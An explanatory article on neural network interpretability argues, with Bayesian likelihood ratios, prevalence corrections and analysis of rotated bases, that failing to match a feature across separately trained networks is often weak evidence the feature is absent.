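# Why failing to match a feature across neural networks is weak evidence that the feature is not shared

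## What a shared feature is and how researchers test for one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers try to describe what the internal parts of a trained network respond to and what those parts do. Such a description is more useful if it also applies to other networks, so researchers take something they have found in network A and look for a counterpart in a separately trained network B. They often find none. How much they can conclude about B from this depends on what they were looking for and where they looked.

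### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for a given input. A layer with *d* neurons turns an input, such as one word of a sentence, into a list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a vector in a *d*-dimensional space. The numbers are the vector's coordinates along a set of axes called the basis. Here, each axis corresponds to one neuron.

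A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is French", but the field has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, while conceding that it is slightly circular. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more strictly, as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it.

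In the simplest case one neuron responds to one property. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay built mostly on the image classifier InceptionV1, described neurons that fire for curves at a particular orientation. They also described a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron of this kind, which responds to several unrelated things, is polysemantic, and because of such neurons Olah and colleagues identified features with directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer; a single neuron is the special case in which all the weight falls on one axis. If features are directions, the activation vector *h* is approximately a sum,

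$$h \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present in the input.

A *d*-dimensional space has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active, but this does little harm when each feature is rare. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

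If features lie along unknown directions, researchers need a method for finding them. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec} z + b_{dec}$$

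The encoder turns the activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers, *z*. The function σ and the training objective keep most of these numbers at zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of *h* from the few nonzero ones. Each entry of the dictionary, called a latent, has an activation (its number in *z*) and a decoder vector (its column in $W_{dec}$), which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Researchers often treat one latent as one feature, although a dictionary may divide a single feature among several latents.

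### The universality hypothesis

The third "speculative claim" in *Zoom In* was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a set of features and the weights that connect them. As support, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in four image models of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that a high correlation between two neurons would not prove that both detect the same feature, since a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could correlate strongly and still differ in important ways.

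Later authors split the hypothesis into several versions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, separate four things that two networks might have in common: their input-output behaviour, the algorithm that produces it, the information in their representations, and the individual components that carry out a specialised job. Barez and colleagues make a coarser distinction between weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. They consider recurring features and circuits decent support for the weak version and judge the strong one less well supported, partly because recent work has found the measurements behind it fragile. A search for matching neurons tests the most concrete version, about individual components, so networks could fail it completely and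 still have everything more abstract in common.

### The matching test, step by step

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) set out the procedure that most later work follows. They trained four copies of an AlexNet-style image classifier from different random starting weights. The four networks reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers asked whether they had also learned the same features.

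The researcher first chooses which units to compare, such as neurons, channels of an image network, or SAE latents, and which layers to search. Li and colleagues compared each unit only with units in the same layer of the other network, whereas Gurnee and colleagues compared every neuron in one GPT-2 model with every neuron in four others, regardless of layer.

Next, the researcher runs both networks on the same inputs and records how strongly each unit responds to each input. Li and colleagues used the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. For language models, the inputs must line up token by token, so *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models that split text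 into tokens the same way.

Then comes a measure of similarity. For unit *i* in A, with activation $a_i$, and unit *j* in B, with activation $b_j$, the usual choice is the Pearson correlation over the shared inputs,

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. It equals 1 when the two units rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation, and it ignores the scale on which each unit fires. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which picks up non-linear dependence as well, and got much the same pairs.

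For SAE latents there is a second option that needs no inputs at all, the cosine similarity between decoder vectors,

$$\cos(e_i, e'_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e'_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e'_j \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It makes sense only if both vectors live in the same space, so researchers use it mainly for two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network. Between different networks it may not even be defined: one pair that Lan and colleagues studied, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, has activation vectors of 512 and 768 numbers. They paired latents by activation correlation instead.

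After measuring the similarity of every pair of units, the researcher matches units in A with units in B. In best-match pairing, each unit of A is matched with the most similar unit of B, and several units of A may have the same match. In one-to-one matching, no unit may be used twice, and an algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. The two methods can give different results. In an example from Li and colleagues, A uses six units to cover the variety of human faces and B uses five. One-to-one matching leaves A's sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner, so it looks like a feature that B lacks. Best-match pairing would let it share a partner with another of A's face units. For SAE latents, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical sets of matched latents.

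The last step is to apply a similarity threshold. A pair that passes it is a match, and a feature fails to match when no candidate in B passes. Gurnee and colleagues say there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. They chose 0.5, which they applied to a neuron's correlation after subtracting its best correlation with randomly rotated versions of the other network's layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same threshold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a latent as shared if one-to-one matching gave it the same partner whether it compared encoder or decoder vectors, and if both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also requires both cosines to pass a threshold.

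| Study | Units | Similarity | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Channels, same layer of two image networks | Correlation | 0.5 | No match for 17% of units in the first convolutional layer, 92% in the fourth |
| Gurnee and colleagues (2024) | Neurons, all layers of GPT2-medium models | Correlation above a rotated baseline | 0.5 | 1,253 of 98,304 neurons pass |
| Paulo and Belrose | Latents of two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M | Encoder and decoder cosine | 0.7 | 42% of latents shared |
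| Gerasimov and colleagues | Latents of 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 | Decoder cosine | 0.7 | A latent reappears in about 75% of other runs on average |

The rates in the table come from different units, measures and cut-offs, so they do not measure the same quantity. The lower two rows compare SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, so an unmatched latent there cannot show that one network has a feature that another lacks.

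### Four things "B lacks the feature" can mean

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in A that fires on French text and on nothing else. She runs A and B on the same mixture of languages, and the best correlation that any neuron of B reaches with A's French unit is 0.33, against a threshold of 0.5. She reports that B lacks the feature. That sentence could make any of four claims:

1. No single unit in B matches A's French unit.
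2. Nobody can read from B's activations, with a linear rule, whether the text is French.
3. B does not compute whether the text is French at all.
4. B computes it but does not use it.

Her result establishes the claim about single units, for the inputs and threshold she chose, but the property could still be linearly readable from several neurons together. For example, sixteen neurons in B might each carry the French signal, with that signal accounting for one ninth of each neuron's variance and the rest coming from other properties, unrelated to French and to one another. Each neuron would then correlate with French at √(1/9), or 0.33, which is what she saw. If she averaged the sixteen, the unrelated parts would largely cancel, and the average would correlate with French at about 0.82. Testing neurons one at a time cannot find this feature because its direction combines many neurons.

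To check for linear readability, she would train a probe, a small classifier that takes B's activations as input and predicts a label, here French or not French. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as linear classifiers trained without changing the network. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use at most *k* neurons, and tested seven language models for more than 100 features, including the language of a document. Setting *k* = 1 comes close to testing whether a single neuron represents the property, while larger values allow combinations of neurons. In early layers, they found many features spread over several polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, properties of the wider context often seemed to have their own neurons, so a network may well have a dedicated French neuron,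 though not every network necessarily does.

If a linear probe fails, B may still compute the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present and whether it can be read linearly, and cites work in which linear probes miss structure that non-linear methods recover. A more powerful probe can succeed even if B does not compute the property. For example, the words of a text determine whether it is French, so a strong enough classifier could work out the answer from any layer that still preserves the words. The probe itself would then have learned to recognise French, so its success would be weak evidence that B does.

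Probing shows that information is available in a representation, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses is different from the network relying on it. Researchers test for reliance by intervening on the activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the height of a mug. The experimenter shifts the activations to raise the probe's estimate of the height, then checks whether the robot reaches higher. For French, researchers would shift B's activations along the direction the probe found and check whether B starts to write French. If nothing changed, B would lack the feature in the causal sense of Barez and colleagues but still have it in the looser sense that a probe can read it.

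If network B does not distinguish French from other text, we would not expect any of its neurons to track French. Likewise, if no linear rule can read a property from B, no single neuron correlates strongly with that property. Inferring absence from a failed match is less safe, because the match would also fail if sixteen neurons each carried a ninth of the signal. Li and colleagues faced this ambiguity in their own data. In the main text they describe the poorly matched filters as unique to one network, but in a caption they write that the other network did not learn them, "at least not by a single neuron". They later suggest that either the representations really are unique or a one-to-one mapping is too simple to show how they correspond.

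The trouble comes from the size of the search. In symbols, a failed match for unit *i* says that

$$\max_{j \in C} \; \mathrm{sim}(i, j) < \tau$$

where τ is the threshold and *C* is the set of candidates. For the first layer of Li and colleagues' networks, *C* held 96 channels. For Paulo and Belrose it held 32,768 latents, a far longer list, but still only the directions that one training run happened to settle on. The directions in which B could store "this text is French" form a continuum, and B could also store it in another layer or in a form that is no direction at all. To get from the inequality to "B lacks the feature", one has to assume that if B did represent French, some member of *C* would carry it cleanly enough to pass. The probability that this happens is the test's sensitivity, and the weight of a failed match depends on it.

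## How much a failed match should change the estimate

The claim that B represents a feature somehow is existential, so one good match is enough to establish it, but a failed match rules out only the candidates searched.

If a match is more probable when the feature is shared than when it is not, a failed match is at least slight evidence that the feature is not shared. The probabilities of a match and of a failure add up to 1 in each case, so a failure must be less probable when the feature is shared. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses this argument to explain why the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true. The argument comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, on whose paper Strevens was commenting. Sober therefore takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. The strength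 of the evidence depends on two properties of the test.

### The weight of a match and the weight of a failure

Besides the sensitivity, *s*, the calculation needs the false-match rate, *f*, which is the probability that the test reports a match when the feature is not shared. By Bayes' theorem, a result multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The two ratios are

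$$\text{match, in favour of "shared":} \quad \frac{s}{f} \qquad\qquad \text{failure, in favour of "not shared":} \quad \frac{1-f}{1-s}$$

Suppose the search for a French neuron has *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.05, and the researcher starts with even odds on whether B has the feature. A match would multiply the odds on "shared" by 6, raising the probability that the feature is shared from 0.50 to 0.86. A failure multiplies the odds on "not shared" by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, which raises the probability of absence from 0.50 to only 0.58. If she had started 80% confident that the feature was shared, perhaps because B writes fluent French, the failure would leave her 75% confident.

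The same failure would be much stronger evidence if the test rarely missed a shared feature. With *s* = 0.95, it would raise her probability that B lacks the feature from 0.5 to 0.95.

| *s* | *f* | Ratio for a match | Ratio for a failure | P(shared) after a match | P(not shared) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
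| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

*Both probabilities assume even odds before the test.*

Whether a match outweighs a failure is therefore a fact about the test, and no general law of evidence makes it so. A match carries more weight when *s*/*f* is greater than (1−*f*)/(1−*s*). Multiplying out gives *s*(1−*s*) > *f*(1−*f*), which rearranges to

$$(s-f)(1-s-f) > 0$$

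If *s* exceeds *f*, the first bracket is positive, so a match is stronger evidence than a failure exactly when *s* + *f* is below 1. At *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the sum is 1 and the two results are equally strong evidence. At *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.25, the sum is 1.20 and a failure is stronger evidence, because the test seldom misses a shared feature but often reports a false match. The condition only compares the two results, and both can be weak evidence. At *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.25, the sum is 0.55, but neither result moves the researcher far from even odds.

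Even if a test never reported a false match, a failure could not multiply the odds by more than 1/(1−*s*), which is 1.43 for *s* = 0.30. Raising the threshold to avoid false matches lowers *f* but usually lowers *s* as well. Suppose a lenient threshold gives *s* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.10, and a strict one gives *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.01. Moving to the strict threshold makes a match stronger evidence, raising its ratio from 6 to 30, but makes a failure weaker evidence, cutting its ratio from 2.25 to 1.41.

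The same problem arises in clinical trials. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. A trial's power, the probability of a significant result if a difference of a given size exists, corresponds to sensitivity here. They cite a survey of 71 trials without a significant result. Only 30% of these were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

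One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding varices (swollen veins). The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800, and they concluded that the treatments were equally effective. If the difference they considered clinically worthwhile had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. At the conventional significance level, it would have had the same chance if there were no difference at all. So *s* and *f* were both about 0.05, the likelihood ratio of the failure was 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the result gave no reason to think a difference more or less likely than before.

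### When nobody knows the sensitivity

The calculations so far assume a value for *s*, but researchers who report unmatched features have seldom measured it. Low values are realistic, since Paulo and Belrose matched fewer than half of the latents even between two dictionaries for the same layer.

Strevens bases his own reading of the slogan on this kind of uncertainty. He imagines an expedition that looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. If the form never existed, the expedition cannot find a fossil of it. If the form did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on where the animals lived, whether any of them fossilised, and whether a fossil lies where the expedition digs. Scientists will judge these things differently, so they can all agree that an unsuccessful dig counts against the form's existence but disagree about whether it probably never existed or nobody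 has looked nearly hard enough. Finding a fossil would settle the matter whatever the value of *s*, because *f* is zero.

Two interpretability researchers could disagree in the same way about the failed match for French. If both accept *f* = 0.05 and start from even odds, but one thinks *s* is 0.90 and the other thinks it is 0.20, the first will put the probability of absence at 0.90 and the second at 0.54. They would also have more to argue about after a match than the fossil hunters do, because two correlated neurons may detect different things, so *f* is not zero.

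Taken to its logical conclusion, the demand for objective probabilities implies that a failed search is scientific evidence against a claim that something exists only if the search covers the whole space. Strevens offers this as an interpretation of what statisticians mean by the slogan, but he suspects that it goes too far.

The demand is easier to meet in feature matching, because a researcher can measure *s* by running the test on features she knows the networks share.

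Without such a measurement, she can still report the range of conclusions that her result allows. Altman and Bland recommend the same for trials in a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004). One of their examples is a trial whose investigators concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent ear infections. The 95% confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%, while the investigators had set out to find a reduction of 25%.

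### From match rates to shared fractions

Many comparisons of networks report the percentage of features that match, which readers can mistake for the percentage that the networks share. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate and worked out a correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction in a few lines, and the same derivation applies directly to features.

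Let *m* be the observed match rate and π the true shared fraction. Some matches come from shared features that the test finds, and the rest from unshared features that it matches by mistake, so

$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a researcher finds matches for 30% of A's features, with a false-match rate of 0.02. What she should conclude depends almost entirely on the sensitivity:

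| *s* | True shared fraction | Fraction of the unmatched features that are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the probability that an unmatched feature is shared, π(1−*s*)/(1−*m*). It uses the estimated shared fraction as the starting probability, so she no longer has to assume even odds.

The equation also limits *s*. If *s* exceeds *f*, the match rate must lie between them, so a match rate of 30% implies a sensitivity of at least 0.30. If the sensitivity is exactly 0.30, a 30% match rate means that B shares all of A's features.

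The correction can also lower the estimate. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a false-positive rate of 0.031. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. When a condition is rare, even a small false-positive rate can account for a large part of the positives. Likewise, if two networks share few features, the match rate may overstate how many they share.

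The estimate becomes less precise as *s* approaches *f*, because the formula divides any error in *m* by *s* − *f*. Suppose the researcher compared 1,000 features in the case where *s* = 0.32. The standard error of her estimate of 0.93 would be about 0.05 if she knew *s* and *f* exactly, but about 0.15 if she had estimated *s* from 100 features known to be shared. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of good information about a test's error rates may be the largest barrier to using the correction.

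A difference in match rates between layers may reflect a difference in *s* as well as in the shared fraction. Li and colleagues' match rate fell from 83% in the first convolutional layer to 8% in the fourth. If *s* were 0.90 and *f* 0.02 in both layers, the shared fraction would fall from 92% to 7%. But if *s* dropped to 0.10 in the fourth layer, for instance because the networks spread features over more channels there, the shared fraction in that layer would be 75%. When error rates differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each group's results with its own error rates.

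### Why repeating a blind test adds little

A researcher might repeat the test because one failure is weak evidence. With *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.05, each independent failure would multiply the odds that the feature is not shared by 1.36, so ten would multiply them by about 21. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is not shared would rise to 0.95.

Repeated attempts to match a feature may not be independent. Repetition helps when each attempt can go wrong for its own reasons. Another of Altman and Bland's examples shows this, using trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a statistically significant effect, but the combined data showed that the drugs reduced mortality by 22%. Most of the trials were too small to detect the effect, and combining them averaged out the chance differences between their patients.

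Running the French neuron search on more text would not produce a match. If B spreads the signal over sixteen neurons, each neuron's true correlation with A's unit is 0.33, and more text would only make the estimate of that value more precise.

Suppose the test can detect only a fraction *v* of shared features and will always miss the rest, however often the researcher runs it. Then the probability that a shared feature fails every time never drops below 1−*v*, so repeated failures can't multiply the odds on "not shared" by more than 1/(1−*v*). If *v* is 0.40 and the test finds a detectable feature three times out of four, the sensitivity of a single run is 0.30, as before. But starting from even odds, repeated failures can no longer raise the probability that the feature is not shared above 0.625.

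Ecologists have a well-developed way of learning from repeated failures. When they survey ponds for toads, they may hear none at a pond where toads live. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, estimate the fraction of occupied sites, ψ, together with the probability $p_t$ of detecting the species on visit *t* if it is present. The probability of detecting nothing at a site in *T* visits is

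$$\psi \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-p_t) + (1-\psi)$$

The first term covers sites where the species is present but observers miss it on every visit, and the second covers sites where it is absent. Sites where observers hear toads on only some visits show how often observers miss toads that are present, which makes it possible to separate the two terms.

MacKenzie and colleagues applied the method to 29 wetland sites in Maryland, which volunteers had visited about nine times each on average. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 sites, or 34%, but the estimated share of sites with toads was 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. That would mean toads were present at roughly four of the 19 sites where nobody heard any. Volunteers seldom missed spring peepers, a species of frog, and heard them at 83% of sites, close to the estimate of 85%.

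The model assumes that observers never record a species where it is absent. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) points out that ecologists have paid less attention to such false detections, the counterpart of *f*, than to missed ones. The basic model also leaves out unexplained differences in detectability between sites. If the toads at some ponds never called, listening on more evenings would not distinguish those ponds from empty ones. MacKenzie and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem, in which the model does not reliably distinguish absence from a run of misses when detection is unlikely on each visit and visits are few.

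A search that tests neurons one at a time can miss a feature spread over sixteen neurons, even when both networks have it. Failure in a different kind of search could add evidence that the feature is not shared, provided that search can find features the neuron search misses. Suppose the neuron search finds 30% of shared features, and a search over combinations of neurons finds 80% of the ones it misses. Both would then fail for only 14% of shared features. If each also has an independent false-match rate of 0.05, a double failure multiplies the odds on "not shared" by about 6.4, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.87.

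## Rotated bases: the same information spread over different neurons

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, so two networks can represent the same features along different axes. Comparing neurons one at a time finds shared features only where the two sets of axes line up.

### Which changes of axes leave the outputs alone

Take a small network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and σ is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Suppose someone reorders the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix *P* and reorders the weights that read from them to match. The outputs do not change at all:

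$$W_2 P^{\top} \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

This holds for any σ that treats all neurons alike. We therefore shouldn't expect neuron 12 of network A to correspond to neuron 12 of network B, which is why matching tests search through all the candidates.

A rotation turns every activation vector in the same way and preserves lengths and angles, but each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. If the network has no activation function, the next layer can undo a rotation *R* exactly, because $W_2 R^{\top} R W_1 = W_2 W_1$. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) use this case in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* to show that a single neuron in a linear network could represent any feature while the outputs stayed the same.

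An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes most of the freedom to rotate a layer's values without changing what the network computes. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the original values by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the only changes of basis that always give the same result before or after it are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. Neither affects matching by correlation if the search covers every neuron.

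The residual stream in transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and Pythia, also has no activation function of its own. It is a vector that runs through the whole network, and each layer adds its output to it. The layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust those matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs. A common kind of normalisation rescales the vector to a fixed length, which a rotation does not disturb, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. One must absorb these factors into the neighbouring weights before rotating the stream. Training may still favour some axes of the stream, and Brown and colleagues cite work that found unusually large features aligned with individual coordinates.

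### What a rotation does to the best match

Suppose A has two neurons, one equal to feature $x_1$ and the other to feature $x_2$, and that the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. B holds the same features rotated by 45 degrees:

$$b_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both of B's neurons correlate with $x_1$ at 1/√2, or 0.71, so the feature has no match at a threshold of 0.8. But B still contains all the information about $x_1$, since $x_1 = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A linear regression of A's neuron on B's two neurons would find these weights and predict $x_1$ perfectly.

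If a rotation spreads a feature evenly over *k* neurons, each of them correlates with it at 1/√*k* in absolute value:

| Neurons carrying the feature | Best single correlation | Variance explained by the best neuron | Variance explained by regression on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 6% | 100% |

The last column stays at 100% because B's neurons are uncorrelated, so the fractions of variance they explain add up. In the earlier French example, averaging sixteen neurons left some unrelated activity behind. Here the other fifteen features are spread over the same sixteen neurons with different patterns of plus and minus signs, and the right weighted sum cancels them exactly.

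In a layer of 512 neurons, a random rotation would leave each of 512 such features with a best correlation of about 0.14 on average. Almost all of them would fall below a threshold of 0.5, even though B has every one. The test's sensitivity and false-match rate would both be close to zero, so the likelihood ratio of a failure would be about 1.

### What the comparisons of neurons found

Real networks fall between perfect agreement and random rotation. In the first convolutional layer of the image networks that Li and colleagues trained, the neurons' best correlations with neurons in another network ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost exact counterparts and others had no close match.

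Their example of six face units in network A and five in network B suggests one reason a shared feature can go unmatched. They supposed that both sets span the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of either set produce the same signals. If so, some weighted sum of B's five units reproduces A's unmatched sixth unit.

Li and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a linear map that predicts each unit of one network from all the units in the same layer of the other. They penalized the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so a strong penalty leaves each unit with few predictors. Without a penalty, the map can use any weighted sum. The table lists the prediction errors alongside the share of units without a one-to-one match.

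| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, penalty 10⁻⁴ | Error, penalty 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| Second | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| Third | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| Fifth | 75% | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, a few units predicted nearly as well as all of them. With a well-chosen penalty, the map used an average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer, with an error of 0.235, and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers mix a local code, where one unit represents a feature, with a "slightly distributed" code, where a few units represent it together. They also found that the networks had subspaces in common but used different basis vectors within them.

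In the three deeper layers the map predicted poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not say whether the representations there are unique or training had settled on a bad map. Their results partly support the second explanation. An unpenalised map can use the same weights as any penalised one, so the best unpenalised map should fit the training data at least as well. Yet a mild penalty lowered the error in every layer, so the unpenalised map had either not finished training or had overfitted. The poor predictions in the deeper layers are therefore another failed search, and nobody has measured its sensitivity.

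To account for rotation, Gurnee and colleagues took each GPT-2 neuron's best correlation with a neuron in a second model and subtracted its best correlation with a randomly rotated layer of that model. A large difference means that both models represent the feature with a dedicated neuron. A small difference could mean that the second model lacks the feature or that it spreads the feature over many neurons.

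"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared models that differed only in their random seed, where shared neurons should be easiest to find. Only 1.26% of neurons counted as universal in Pythia-160M, about the same share as in GPT2-medium, though 4.16% did in GPT2-small. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some respond to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current token, and one to medical text. They are mostly inactive and occasionally fire strongly. The other neurons' values before the activation function typically follow a bell curve, as the sum of many small, unrelated contributions would. One would expect this if each of these neurons carried a little of many features, but it does not show that the other models carry the same features.

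Each neuron's best correlation was similar in all four of the other models, with the highest and lowest differing by only 0.049 on average. A neuron with no match in one model will therefore usually have no match in the others, so the last three failures add little evidence to the first. If A spreads its features over many neurons, each of those neurons is an arbitrary mixture of features, and the other models may not have a neuron with the same mixture.

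### Whether training leads to the same axes

Because ReLU treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions, training might find the same axes each time. Brown and colleagues tested this on image networks in two ways.

They first tested whether a network works equally well with any choice of axes. They took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its activation function. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and then repeated the procedure layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose by about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights. The choice of axes therefore matters in a network with activation functions.

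They then tested whether two networks arrive at the same good axes. They took pairs of networks trained from different starting weights and reordered the neurons to make each pair as similar as possible. The networks were still far from a full match, and widening them up to 32-fold hardly changed the similarity. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks were even less similar by this measure than two untrained ones. Evidently, many sets of axes work well, and independent training runs end up with different ones.

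Some earlier evidence suggested instead that wide networks differ by little more than the order of their neurons. Other researchers had found that, after reordering the neurons, they could average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy. But Brown and colleagues found that this loss also shrinks with width without reordering, and when one of the two networks is random. They attribute much of the effect to wide networks tolerating noise in their weights.

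They could also align the axes by copying the first two blocks of layers from one network into another, freezing them, and training the rest from new starting weights. The later neurons then matched much better, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. Two networks with the same architecture, task and data can therefore have very different match rates depending on whether their early layers are the same. Some of the improvement may come from the later layers learning more similar features, since they now receive the same inputs.

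### Comparing subspaces instead of neurons

If individual neurons are the wrong unit of comparison, groups of neurons may do better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, represent a neuron by the list of its activations over many inputs, which they treat as a vector *z*. A group *X* of neurons in one network and a group *Y* in another match if every neuron in each group is close to some weighted sum of the neurons in the other:

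$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x, \mathrm{span}(Y)) \le \varepsilon \lVert z_x \rVert \;\text{ for all } x \in X, \qquad \mathrm{dist}(z_y, \mathrm{span}(X)) \le \varepsilon \lVert z_y \rVert \;\text{ for all } y \in Y$$

Here span(*Y*) is the set of all weighted sums of the neurons in *Y*, and ε is a tolerance. An algorithm starts with both complete layers and removes neurons that fail the condition until all the remaining neurons satisfy it. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons that remain.

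Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights for each of several image architectures, then compared their layers using a measure called subspace match. Layers near the input, and in most cases those near the output, scored fairly high, but scores were very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. In their conclusion, they asked whether the networks had learned completely different representations or whether subspace match was a bad measure.

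If B's layer were an exact rotation of A's, the two would have the same span and every neuron would be matched. These low scores are therefore evidence that one layer is not simply a linear transformation of the other.

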